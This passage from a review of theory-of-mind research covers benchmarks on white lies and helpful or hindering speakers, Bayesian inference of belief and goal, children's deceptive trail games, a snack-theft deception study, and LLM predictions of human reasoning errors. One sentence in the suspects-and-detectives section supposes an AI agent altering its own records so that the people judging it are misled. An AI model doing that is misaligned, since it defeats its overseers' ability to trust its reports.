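DeepSeek-V3 chose the right motive from a list of options 75% of the time. When it had to write the motive itself, it scored between 26% and 36%, depending on the marking method. GPT-4o's score fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the options had guided the models and that, without them, the models struggle to work out why people tell white lies.

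This conclusion is uncertain because no human graded the sentences. Two methods matched each sentence to the option most similar in wording or meaning, and the third used DeepSeek-V3 to judge. Random matching among four options would give 25%, which is close to most of the scores. A good answer could also resemble a wrong option. For example, "Jamey says he has to work so that he won't hurt Pearl's feelings" shares several words with the option that he actually has to work. Human raters would need to read the sentences to establish how much of the drop is real.

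Another weakness of the multiple-choice questions is that every conversation contains a lie. A predictor that called every statement false would get full marks for comprehension, and one that always chose the kindest motive would do well on justification. The models scored too low to have been following these rules, but a future model could learn them. Adding conversations in which Jamey really does have to work would prevent this.

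### Helping and hindering

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) includes both well-intentioned and ill-intentioned speakers. The test has 225 scenes in which two simulated people move around an apartment. Each scene is split between a short video and a text, so a model needs both. The characters talk in 150 of the scenes, usually because one asks the other where something is.

In one scene, Kevin asks Jessica where a magazine is, and she sends him to a cabinet in the bedroom. He finds no magazine there. Jessica may have been trying to help but been wrong about where it was, or she may have known and misled him. Her answer depends on both her belief and her goal.

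| Jessica's belief | She wants to help | She wants to hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Names the right place | Names a wrong place |
| Mistaken | Names a wrong place | May name the right place by accident |

Whether a statement is true therefore does not by itself show whether the speaker is honest. If Mary wants to mislead John but is wrong about where the beer is, she may tell him its actual location by mistake.

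Shi and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by specifying some of the unknowns in the question. They might ask, "If Jessica knows what is inside the cabinet, is she trying to help Kevin?" The answer is that she is trying to hinder him. In other questions, they specify the goal and ask about the belief. If Mary was trying to hinder John when she sent him to the coffee table, the coffee table is where she is least likely to think the beer is. The remaining questions are about what one person believes the other wants. For example, someone who moves a book from where another person put it may be hindering him, or may think he wanted it moved.

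Each kind has 300 questions with three options each. Eighteen people averaged 93.5% on a sample of 90 questions. The best general model in the original study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4%, and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. Most models could work out a speaker's belief when told in the question that she was helping, but struggled when told that she was hindering.

In one case, Jessica knows there is no beer in the fridge but sends Michael there to get some. Gemini wrongly answered that she was least likely to be hindering him. It explained that she had told him where to look and had not tried to stop him going there.

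### Inferring belief and goal together

Without these assumptions in the question, an observer has to infer both things at once. If $b$ is the speaker's belief, $g$ her goal and $u$ what she says, and if belief and goal were independent beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(b,g \mid u) \propto P(b)\,P(g)\,P(u \mid b,g)$$

Suppose that before Jessica answers Kevin, an observer gives a 30% chance that she is wrong about where the magazine is and a 10% chance that she wants to hinder him. The probability that she is honest but mistaken is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that she is informed but hostile is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Either would lead her to name a wrong place. If she does name a wrong place, the chance that she is hostile is 0.07 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 21%, ignoring the less likely case in which she is both mistaken and hostile.

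That is about twice the original 10%, because her false statement has ruled out that she is both informed and helpful. The statement doesn't help the observer choose between the two remaining explanations. For that, the observer needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose the magazine was on the table all along.

| Further observation | Probability if honest but mistaken | Probability if informed but hostile | Chance that she is hostile |
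|---|---|---|---|
| She lets Kevin search the cabinet | 95% | 95% | 21% |
| She had looked straight at the table just before he asked | 5% | 60% | 76% |
| She later wants the magazine and goes to the cabinet herself | 80% | 5% | 2% |

The first observation is the kind of evidence Gemini relied on, but it is useless here because both explanations predict it. The other two are evidence about what Jessica believed, but they also change the conclusion about her goal. Before she spoke, the observer could have inferred nothing from her glance at the table about whether she was hostile. Once she has given a false answer, the glance makes an honest mistake much less likely.

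*Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* gives a rule for the simpler case in which the hearer already has a view of what the speaker believes. David tells a computer system that Mark isn't here. The system believes that Mark is here and that David believes so too. It therefore infers that David wants it to believe what he said, but not that he believes it himself, which amounts to recognising a deception. In Jessica's case, the rule would work only after the observer had settled whether she knew where the magazine was.

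### Running a planner backwards

Shi and colleagues wrote a program called LIMP that infers a person's belief and goal from her actions, as the food-truck model did, but also takes account of what people say.

LIMP first uses one model to list the actions in the video and another to combine them with the text. For each answer option, it then forms a hypothesis about the person's belief, her goal and her view of the other person's goal. Finally, GPT-4o estimates how likely each of her actions and remarks would be if the hypothesis were true, and LIMP multiplies these estimates. For example, someone who has just put a potato in the fridge and wants to hinder the other person is unlikely to say that it is there.

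LIMP scored 76.6%, while GPT-4o alone scored 50.6%. Giving GPT-4o an accurate list of the actions raised its score only to 53.2%, so most of LIMP's improvement did not come from more accurate information about the actions. Shi and colleagues suggest that language models are better at producing a lie for a given belief and goal than at recognising one, and LIMP turns the task of recognising a lie into one of producing it.

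LIMP still depends on the video model's output. In one scene, that output wrongly stated that Michael had taken wine from the bathroom cabinet. This made Sarah's false directions look true, so LIMP inferred that she was helping.

### Later scores

In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed a program that automatically selects which beliefs and goals to include in the calculation and how much of the story to consider. With GPT-4o, it scored 81.4%. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each scene into a list of actions. An ordinary program then worked out where everything was and who had seen or heard what, and the language model used this record to answer.

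*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian approach with a method called PIP-ToM. The method keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard, said and did, and limits which conclusions each piece of evidence can support. It treats Jessica's answer as something she said to Kevin, not as a fact about where the magazine is.

| | Belief | Help or hinder | Belief about the other's goal | Average |
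|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, original study | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 76.6% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Yi's state tracking with GPT-4o | 88.7% | 92.0% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89.7% | 84.7% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 96.7% | 94.6% |

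GPT-5.4 alone did better than LIMP or AutoToM did with GPT-4o. With PIP-ToM, it slightly exceeded the human average, though that average comes from only 18 people. Scores from different studies are not strictly comparable, because the researchers gave the models different inputs. For example, GPT-4o alone scored 63.6% when Zhang and colleagues gave it a text version of the scenes, and 41.8% in Yi's study.

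### How much a model has to infer

Yi and colleagues argue that the hard part of such tests is mostly reading the story correctly and keeping track of events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.6% on MuMA-ToM when it reasoned step by step, but 88.6% with their program's record of events. If judging the speaker's motives were the main difficulty, a better record should not have helped so much.

Liao and colleagues have contrary evidence. When they let PIP-ToM with GPT-4o use the whole story instead of each person's own evidence, its score on whether someone was helping or hindering hardly changed. When they removed the part that matches evidence to conclusions, that score fell from 84.3% to 67.7%. Their system needed information about what a remark was evidence of, in addition to what happened and who saw it.

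The wording of the questions helps explain why Yi's method works so well. If Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, she was hindering Kevin if he finds it empty and helping him if he finds the magazine. With the outcome of the search, a model can get the answer from this rule without estimating how likely Jessica was to be mistaken.

Even so, both tests require a model to infer whether a speaker is trustworthy from what she knew, what she said and what happened next, although MuMA-ToM's questions supply part of the answer. Hi-ToM's fixed trust rule made this inference unnecessary.

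A harder test would drop the assumption about what Jessica knows and have a model estimate how likely she is to be hostile. In one version of the scene, she would look at the table just before Kevin asks, and in the other, she would not have been in the room since someone put the magazine there. Her words and Kevin's failed search would be the same in both, but a model that infers her belief and goal together should estimate a higher probability of hostility in the first.

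## Planting physical evidence to mislead an observer

Jessica misled Kevin by telling him something. She could instead have planted evidence, such as footprints or an open door, and left him to draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who plants evidence well seems to need a model of how the observer will interpret it, and an observer who suspects a trick seems to need a model of the planter's plan. Psychologists have studied how children plant evidence in hiding games, and how adults both plant and interpret it in a game about stolen snacks.

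### The puppet with inky feet

In *Small-scale deceit*, Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989) tested 50 children aged two and a half to five. They used a board game so that the children didn't have to follow the long story of the standard false-belief task. A white wipeable cloth covered the board, and five containers with lids stood on it.

In the game Toru Goushiki describes in *Understanding Mental-State and Executive Function in Deception*, the child and the experimenters first took turns hiding a treasure and looking for it. The child then met a puppet whose feet left inky footprints on the cloth. The child wiped the prints off with a sponge and used fresh ones to find the treasure. In the last stage, one experimenter (the seeker) left the room. The child and the other experimenter made the puppet hide the treasure, leaving a trail of footprints to the right container. The child then had to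 help the puppet keep the seeker from finding the treasure. On each new round, the researchers asked for another way of doing this.

Some of the children's methods would mislead a seeker more than others. Suppose she looks first where a trail of footprints leads, and otherwise guesses.

| What the child does | What the seeker finds | Chance that she looks in the right container first |
|---|---|---|
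| Nothing | A trail to the treasure | 100% |
| Lays a false trail beside the true one | Two trails | 50% |
| Wipes away the true trail | No trail | 20% |
| Wipes away the true trail and lays a false one | A trail to an empty container | 0% |

Wiping leaves the seeker ignorant. Only the last method gives her one particular false belief.

According to *Interpersonal influences on young children's understanding of mind*, a thesis that reviews this research, 90% of the children aged two and a half or just over three took active steps to deceive the seeker, even when destroying evidence is not counted. Chandler and colleagues concluded that children of two and a half understand that people can have false beliefs. Most children don't pass the Sally–Anne task until well over a year later.

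### Controls for the trail game

The psychologist Paul Harris objected that a child might only want to draw the seeker away from the treasure, with no idea of what the seeker would believe. Other critics thought that the children might enjoy stamping and wiping. Much of what a child could do with a sponge and an inky puppet would hide the treasure's location by accident, and the children had practised wiping a few minutes earlier.

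Sodian, Taylor, Harris and Perner (1991) repeated the game with two main changes. They gave the child hints one at a time to see how much help she needed, and before the search began they asked her where the seeker would look and what the seeker would think.

They confirmed that even children of two and a half could do deceptive things. But the two- and three-year-olds did so less often and less systematically than the four-year-olds, and only after prompting. Few children of any age laid a false trail. When asked where the seeker would look and what she would think, the younger ones often answered with the treasure's real location. A child might wipe away every footprint and then say that the seeker would look in the right container and think the treasure was there. Some children said this even after watching her search an empty container on an earlier round.

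In a second experiment, the child sometimes faced a competitor, who stole the treasure if he found it, and sometimes a collaborator, who handed it over. Children who understand what footprints do will wipe them away only for the competitor, while those who just like wiping will do it for both. Most four-year-olds treated the two differently, but only 17% of the two- and three-year-olds did so consistently.

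This control is good evidence against the first study's conclusion, but a child who fails it may still have some idea of what a trail will make someone think. To help the collaborator, children also had to leave the footprints alone, which may be hard for a three-year-old with a sponge within reach.

Hala, Chandler and Fritz replied in 1991 with a study of more than 70 three- and four-year-olds. When asked to predict the seeker's belief, the youngest children did about as well as the oldest. The study also compared deceiving with helping and found no difference between the age groups. Goushiki reports that Sodian later pointed out a flaw in that comparison. A trail already led to the treasure when children were asked to deceive, but not when they were asked to help. Three-year-olds might have laid tracks to an empty container because the full one already had some. In Sodian and colleagues'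 own experiment, a trail led to the treasure in both cases.

### Laying a trail and foreseeing the belief

Ruffman and his colleagues proposed in 1993 that deception takes three separate abilities. A child must be able to carry out the deceptive act, understand that beliefs can be false, and be aware that her act will produce a false belief. The trail game shows that some two-year-olds have the first ability, but researchers dispute whether they have the other two.

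In Hala's *Acting upon versus telling about false-beliefs* (1989), 30 children aged three to four played the trail game and did a standard task about a moved object. The youngest did poorly on the standard task but well when asked what their own misleading clues would lead their opponent to believe.

*The role of personal involvement in accessing false-belief understanding* (Hala, 1994) then tested whether three-year-olds do better when the trick is their own. In the first study, 40 of them moved an object to fool somebody. 87.5% correctly said where the victim would look, and 70% where she would think the object was. When 20 other three-year-olds watched an experimenter plan and carry out the trick, only 40% were right about the victim's belief. A last study included children who planned a trick but did not carry it out. Of these, 75% were right about where the victim would look and 70%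 about what she would think, which was about as good as the children who both planned the trick and carried it out. Planning therefore seems to matter more than handling the objects.

Hala takes this as evidence that three-year-olds understand false beliefs and show it when they have a reason to think about them. A simpler explanation is that a child who has planned to send someone to the wrong place may answer both questions by repeating her plan. "She'll do what I want her to do" is the right answer whenever the trick works. An experimenter could test this by letting the child notice that the victim has been peeping through the window. A child who repeats her plan will still name the wrong place, but one who considers what the victim has seen will not.

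Sodian (1991) found much less deception among young children in a game with no trails. A child hid a star in one of two boxes, and then a kind king or a robber asked where it was. Only one of the nine children under three and a half ever pointed the robber to the empty box. In another version, the children advised a puppet who wanted to keep the star from the robber. A quarter of those under three and a half told her to point to the empty box, compared with 89% of those between four and a half and five.

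Three- and four-year-olds found it easier to stop a competitor physically than to mislead him by pointing or lying, so a lack of interest in beating him doesn't explain their trouble. Sodian concluded that three-year-olds lack the concept of a false belief. Russell and his colleagues suggested in 1991 that young children instead struggle to direct attention away from a prize they can see. In their game, a child won a chocolate by pointing to whichever of two boxes was empty, and 11 of 17 three-year-olds kept failing. When another team repeated the game in 1996, three-year-olds did well.

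These studies show that planting false clues is poor evidence that a child means to create a false belief, because a child can wipe away a trail and still expect the seeker to know where it led. They don't settle when children become able to plant clues with that aim.

### Suspects and detectives

Adults understand false beliefs, so researchers can ask how many layers of reasoning they use. Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Leave a trace* with a game in which one of two flatmates takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs on the way back to his room. A detective sees the flat, the crumbs and where each flatmate started, and must judge who took the snack.

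Their recursive simulation model has four kinds of player. Each one after the first reasons about the one before.

| Player | What the player assumes | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive suspect | Nothing about a detective | Takes a short route |
| Naive detective | The suspects take short routes | Blames the flatmate whose short routes are likelier to leave crumbs there |
| Sophisticated suspect | The detective is naive | Weighs a short route against the risk of blame |
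| Sophisticated detective | The suspects plan to mislead a naive detective | Blames the flatmate whose misleading routes are likelier to leave crumbs there |

A juror who wonders whether the police planted the blood is in the same position as the sophisticated detective, and so is anyone who judges an AI agent by records the agent could have altered.

The suspect chooses a route $p$ by its cost:

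$$C(p) = w\,\mathrm{len}(p) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{accusation}(p)$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(p)$ is the route's length, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The accusation term is the probability that the detective one level down will blame the suspect, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1, and a suspect with a low $w$ will walk further to avoid blame. A naive suspect considers only the route's length.

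Suppose a thief gives length a weight $w$ of 0.7 when choosing between two routes home, and a lower score is better. The direct route has a length of 0.2 and a 90% risk of blame, which rescales to 0.4, so it scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. A detour past his flatmate's door has a length of 0.4 and a 30% risk of blame, which rescales to −0.2, so it scores 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22. He should take the detour. With a $w$ of 0.9, the direct route would score 0.22 and the detour 0.34, so he should go straight home.

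People don't always choose the route with the lowest $C(p)$, so the model makes each route's probability proportional to $e^{-C(p)/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the choice varies. If the thief with a $w$ of 0.7 has only these two routes, he takes the detour 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and 98% of the time at 0.01.

The crumb is equally likely to fall on any tile of the route back. To find how likely suspect $s$ is to leave one at a given spot $e$, the model adds up all the routes that cross it:

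$$P(e \mid s) = \sum_{p \text{ through } e} \frac{P(p \mid s)}{n(p)}$$

where $n(p)$ is the number of tiles on the route. The detective then applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities.

Suppose the detective thinks flatmates A and B are equally likely to be the thief. She finds a crumb in a spot where a naive A would leave one with a probability of 0.05 and a naive B with a probability of 0.20. If she is naive, she blames A with a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, and B with a probability of 80%.

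Now suppose both flatmates would plan to mislead the detective. A would favour this spot because it points to B, and B would avoid it. If the probability of leaving the crumb there becomes 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, a sophisticated detective puts the probability that A is guilty at 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%, so the crumb now points to A instead of B.

A detective who isn't sure whether the flatmates are scheming should average the two sets of figures. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the probabilities become 0.10 and 0.15, and she should put the probability that A is guilty at 40%. She should suspect A more than B only if she is over 75% sure that they are scheming. The model goes no further, but a suspect who expected a sophisticated detective might try a double bluff and walk straight home.

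### How people behaved as suspects

In the first experiment, 100 adults drew routes tile by tile on plans of nine flats, for each of the two flatmates. Half drew routes for only fetching a snack. The other half drew routes for stealing a third flatmate's snack, knowing that the thief would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back and wanted to avoid leaving obvious evidence.

The would-be deceivers took longer routes back, as the model predicts. Teo and colleagues estimate the increase at about 2.2 steps (95% interval 1.4 to 3.0). Both groups took routes of similar length on the way to the fridge, when no crumbs would fall. People added steps only where doing so could affect the evidence, which suggests that they were thinking about what a detective would find.

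The model's deceivers added 4.5 steps, about twice as many as people did. Its routes were still closer to people's than those of a comparison model that chose at random from all possible routes.

It is less clear that people were trying to frame the other flatmate. They often wandered around the kitchen, which protects a thief even if it doesn't implicate anyone else. Suppose crumbs on the last four tiles before his door would give him away. A crumb would land on one of those tiles 40% of the time on a 10-tile route, but only 20% of the time on a 20-tile route. A thief could follow the rule "go home the long way" without working out whom the detective would blame for a crumb on each tile. Teo and colleagues did not compare their model with such a rule.

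### GPT-4o as a suspect

Teo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same tasks, with the pictures, written instructions and a list of where everything stood, and asked it to reason step by step. Only 28% of its responses were valid paths. Another 65% broke the rules, for example by going through walls, and 7% were not paths at all. The valid paths were not longer when the model had to mislead a detective than when it had to fetch a snack.

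This doesn't rule out that GPT-4o understood the purpose of misleading evidence. In Hagendorff's written stories, the earlier GPT-4 always chose to put the false label on the wrong box. It had only two options there, whereas a thief's route needs dozens of correct steps around the furniture. A model might correctly pick the other flatmate's door as the place to leave crumbs and still be unable to plan a route there without going through walls. The valid paths may also be unrepresentative, since short, simple routes are easier to draw without a mistake. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither result is a good guide to what current models can do.

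### How people behaved as detectives

Another 100 adults took part in the second experiment. They first drew a few routes as a suspect, to learn how the crumbs ended up where they did. They then looked at 27 scenes with crumbs on the floor and judged which of two flatmates had left them, using a slider that ran from "definitely" one to "definitely" the other. Half believed that somebody had simply fetched a snack, while the others knew that the thief had wanted to avoid incriminating himself.

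The warned detectives were less certain. Their answers were about 10 points closer to the middle of the slider, which ran 50 points either way. The recursive model predicts this, because misleading routes make the crumbs less informative. But detectives would also be less certain if they simply trusted the crumbs less after a warning, without imagining any routes.

To test whether people needed to imagine routes, Teo and colleagues compared several models with the average judgements. One was a heuristic that used only the four straight-line distances from the two flatmates to the fridge and the crumbs. The table gives each model's score on the Akaike information criterion, which is lower, and therefore better, when a model fits closely and has few adjustable numbers.

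| Model of the detective | Unwarned detectives | Warned detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive simulation | 206.22 | 203.02 |
| Distance heuristic | 207.16 | 184.87 |
| Suspects take any possible route at random | 200.85 | 203.24 |
| GPT-4o's own judgements | 232.45 | 212.51 |

The heuristic fits the warned detectives' judgements best by a wide margin, even after the penalty for its five adjustable numbers. The recursive model does no better than a model whose suspects wander at random. The recursive model's predictions still correlate well with people's judgements (0.93), though slightly less than the heuristic's (0.95). GPT-4o's figures cover only the 47% of its responses that contained a usable number.

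Teo and colleagues also replaced the simulated routes with the ones that people had drawn in the first experiment. If detectives who had been warned imagined suspects trying to mislead them, the deceivers' routes should have predicted their judgements better than the naive suspects' routes. Instead, the correlation was 0.56 with the deceivers' routes and 0.76 with the naive suspects' routes. Neither version fitted well, partly because people's routes left much of the floor uncovered. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the detectives were imagining the wrong kind of suspect.

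The unwarned detectives' results are a reason to be cautious about the whole comparison. A model of random wandering explained their judgements slightly better than a model of efficient planning, although other research has found that people readily infer goals from efficient movement. In these flats, the crumbs were probably closer to the more likely thief so often that almost any sensible model would do well. A better test would use crumbs like the one in the worked example, which points to B if the suspects are naive and to A if they are scheming. The distance heuristic can make a warned detective less sure of B, but it gives her no reason to switch to A.

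### Why planting may be easier than detecting

Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deceptive actions but struggle to reason about other people's deceptive plans. Their data show only that the suspects' routes fit a model of someone who anticipates a detective's inference, and that the detectives' judgements can be explained without assuming they reasoned about the suspect's plan. The comparison was uneven because only the detective model was tested against a well-chosen heuristic.

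The difference is still plausible, because a thief needs only one route and can stop at the first that looks safe. A sophisticated detective has to consider every route either flatmate might have chosen, and each route depends on what that flatmate expected a simpler detective to think. Teo and colleagues suggest that people's simulations become unreliable at this depth of reasoning, or that people prefer an easier method. They cite earlier research in which people often did no better than chance at detecting lies, and did better when they relied on simple cues. Similarly, among Hala's three-year-olds, those who planned a trick predicted its effect far better than those who watched one.

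A detective may be able to notice that something is wrong without reconstructing the plan. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) proposes that a player protect himself against an opponent who reasons one level deeper by checking whether the opponent behaves as expected and treating a mismatch as a sign of deception. Suppose the crumb lies in a far corner of the kitchen, where a naive A would leave one with a probability of 0.002 and a naive B with a probability of 0.004. Using Bayes' rule, a naive detective would put the probability that B left it at 67%. But a naive flatmate would rarely leave a crumb there, so she has good reason to doubt that either of them was simply walking home.

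She still doesn't know who did it, and can only refuse to follow the evidence. In the paper's games, a suspicious player may quit to avoid exploitation, even if he loses something by quitting. An opponent who reasons more deeply can learn to manipulate this response too, but has less freedom because the deception now has to look like ordinary behaviour.

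## Predicting other people's errors of reasoning

A detective who follows planted crumbs reaches a false conclusion because the evidence is misleading. A person can also reach a false conclusion from sound and complete evidence by reasoning badly. A predictor who reasons well and assumes that this person will too will mispredict what she concludes.

### A positive test on a cow

Suppose 2% of the cows in a region have a certain disease. A test flags 70% of sick cows and 10% of healthy ones. A farmer who knows all three figures tests a cow picked at random, and the result is positive. A vet asks her how likely it is that the cow is sick.

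Out of 1,000 cows, 20 are sick, and a test flags 14 of those 20. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy cows. So 14 of the 112 flagged cows are sick, or 12.5%. In problems like this, many people greatly overestimate this percentage because they neglect the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

| How the farmer reasons | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Uses all three figures | 12.5% |
| Gives the share of sick cows that the test flags | 70% |
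| Compares 70% with 10% and ignores how rare the disease is | 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5% |
| Subtracts the share of healthy cows that the test flags from 100% | 90% |

A predictor who knows only that she will neglect the base rate can't tell which of the last three answers she will give. He needs to represent which figures she uses and what she does with them, without letting his own answer of 12.5% influence his prediction.

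One way to build such an error into an evidence model is to weaken the base rate in Bayes' rule with a weight $w$:

$$\frac{P(\text{sick})}{P(\text{healthy})} = \frac{0.70}{0.10}\times\left(\frac{0.02}{0.98}\right)^{w}$$

With $w = 1$, the answer is 12.5%, and with $w = 0$, it is 87.5%. A farmer who gives the base rate half its proper weight ($w = 0.5$) says 50%. But the formula poorly describes the farmer who says 70%. She has answered the question of how often the test flags a sick cow, rather than underweighting the base rate.

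### The argument from error

A predictor who simulates runs his own reasoning on the other person's inputs. If he gets those inputs right, his prediction should reflect any bias in his own reasoning. Yet people often fail to foresee biases that they share. Stich and Nichols concluded that people must be using a theory of how minds work, and that the theory leaves those biases out. *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and colleagues, 1996) describes the underlying test as one of cognitive penetrability, or whether a prediction depends on what the predictor knows or believes about psychology. It should if he uses a theory, but not if he simulates.

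Nichols, Stich and colleagues based an experiment on the psychologist Ellen Langer's finding that people ask more money for a lottery ticket they chose than for one they were handed. Observers watched a videotape of someone receiving a ticket and tried to predict the selling price, but they failed to predict the difference between the two conditions. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues then tried to reproduce Langer's effect and couldn't. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995), Nichols, Stich and Leslie reply that this doesn't matter, because the sellers in their own study did show the effect and the observers still failed to predict it. This reply is inadequate, because if the difference between the sellers was a fluke, nothing on the tape could have helped anyone predict it.

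A study by Loewenstein and Adler supports the argument more firmly. It used the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once you own it. Students examined a mug with their school's logo. About half of them, chosen at random, imagined owning it and said whether they would keep it or trade it for each of 40 amounts, from 25 cents to $10. Then every student received a mug and made the same choices for real. In one group, students predicted on average that they would trade the mug for $3.73, but they then asked for $5.40. Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46, so making a low prediction seems to have lowered the real price.

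The students were predicting their own behavior a few minutes ahead, so a difference between two people's minds can't explain the error. Simulation theorists can still say that the inputs were wrong, because imagining owning a mug differs from owning one. Nichols and colleagues answer that if people can't pretend to own a mug they have just examined, their pretending must be very unreliable, which makes it a mystery why everyday predictions succeed so often.

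This answer is less convincing than it sounds, because a student may imagine that they own the mug and still feel no reluctance to give it up. Simulation could then fail for attachments and fears while working well for inferences. The farmer's problem would be a fairer test, because a predictor who has the same three figures doesn't need to imagine anything else.

A test of simulation would also have to account for how the predictor reasons. If he would have said 70% himself, simulation leads him to predict that the farmer will say 70%, and he is right without knowing that either of them has made a mistake. If he works out 12.5%, simulation leads him to predict, wrongly, that the farmer will say 12.5%. Failing to foresee an error is evidence against simulation only when the predictor would have made the error himself.

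### Too generous and too cynical

Saxe objects that the wrong-inputs reply can't explain why errors run in a particular direction, and this objection also applies to adults. They generally overestimate how closely others follow logic and probability, which is partly why famous experiments on bias and obedience surprise people. In some situations, however, they underestimate it.

In a study by Kruger and Gilovich, husbands and wives separately rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, then predicted their spouse's ratings. They expected their spouses to claim more responsibility for the good events than for the bad. In fact, their spouses claimed about equal responsibility for both. Undergraduates who had never met the couples overestimated the self-serving bias even more.

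If a wife predicts her husband's claims by simulating him, and she takes equal credit herself, she should predict that he will too. To predict a bias that neither of them has, she needs a prior belief about how people behave, such as "people flatter themselves". Short and Riggs maintain that simulation theory can account for errors in both directions. But if beliefs about human nature adjust the inputs to the simulation, the account already mixes simulation with theory, and Saxe allows that such a mixture would fit all the evidence.

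Nichols and Stich later partly revised their view. They observed that people are bad at predicting biased decisions and perceptual illusions but better at predicting one another's inductive inferences, and suggested that the accurate predictions come from simulation. Saxe disagrees because a rough theory is also right most of the time, which is why people rely on it.

### Adding mistakes to a Bayesian observer

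Bayesian models of theory of mind usually assume a capable planner whose actions are slightly random. Such a model has trouble with someone who locks herself out of her house. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, give the observer a more fallible agent to reason about. It can go wrong in three places:

- **Goals:** At each step there is a small chance that the agent swaps its goal for a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". It may later correct itself.
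- **Plans:** The agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then thinks again.
- **Actions:** Now and then the agent does something other than what it planned.

Most planning errors come from the second part. While it is planning, the agent considers possible positions $s$ on the way to its goal $g$, and explores each with a probability that depends on its estimated total cost $f(s,g)$:

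$$P(\text{explore } s) \propto e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$$

The estimate adds the cost of reaching $s$ to a guess at the cost of getting from $s$ to the goal. A larger $\gamma$ makes the search more random. In a maze with locked doors, the guess leaves out the doors, so an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead may set off without the keys it needs. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its moves.

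How long a mistake lasts helps to identify its cause. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys may have planned correctly and just made a slip in carrying out the plan. If she gets as far as the bus stop, she more likely planned badly. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a slip, the probability of three slips in a row is only 1 in 8,000, while a single failure to think ahead explains the whole walk.

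In the first experiment, 18 people watched an agent move through mazes towards one of three gems. Each key could open only one door. In one maze, the agent needed more keys than it had to reach the red gem, but it used its only key on the first door and got stuck at the second. People and the new model both identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although the agent could no longer reach it. The standard model, which assumes that agents plan fully, with some noise, shifted towards the yellow gem because it was the only one still within reach.

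The new model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 across all the mazes, and at 0.86 in a second experiment, in which 27 people watched an agent spell words with blocks. Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better than the new model when the agent had only slipped, but much worse when it had planned badly in the maze. In the block task, the standard model also did well when the agent planned badly, probably because the agent undid its bad plans within a move or two, so they looked like slips.

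People could notice a mistake without identifying what kind it was. When asked after some of the block scenes, 70% noticed that a mistake had happened, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

Participants in both experiments saw the mistake before they had to interpret it. Predicting a mistake is harder, as it was with the burglar's confession. The model could be run forwards to generate likely mistakes, but the experiments didn't test whether people can do the same. The model's agents also know their surroundings and go wrong only in how they act. To cover the farmer, the model would have to allow for mistakes in how she gets from her evidence to her belief, not just in how she gets from her goal to her actions.

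### Language models and gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested whether language models can predict people's imperfect choices. The models had to predict which of two gambles a participant would choose. The researchers analysed 9,831 problems from a large collection of such decisions, each answered by at least 15 people.

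The researchers compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so someone following the rule would choose it over a certain $5. The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step.

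| Whose answers | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o predicted that people would follow the rule almost without exception, but they followed it less consistently than that. Step-by-step reasoning brought predictions closer to the rule but barely improved their accuracy. The correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and the rule was 0.41 when it answered directly and 0.93 when it reasoned, while the correlation with people's choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

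The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is somewhat inflated. The models, when they reasoned, gave a single answer to each problem, A or B, as the rule does, while the figure for people is based on the proportion who chose each gamble. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked the models for proportions, so this difference in format can't explain the whole gap. GPT-4o also predicted people's choices better than the rule does (0.61 against 0.48), so its rare departures from the rule tended to bring its predictions closer to those choices.

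The people choosing between gambles may also not have been making errors. Someone who takes the certain $5 may have understood both options and dislike risk. A wrong answer about the cow is a mistake whatever the farmer prefers, but a choice between gambles can depend on preference, so it is an imperfect guide to whether models can predict bad reasoning.

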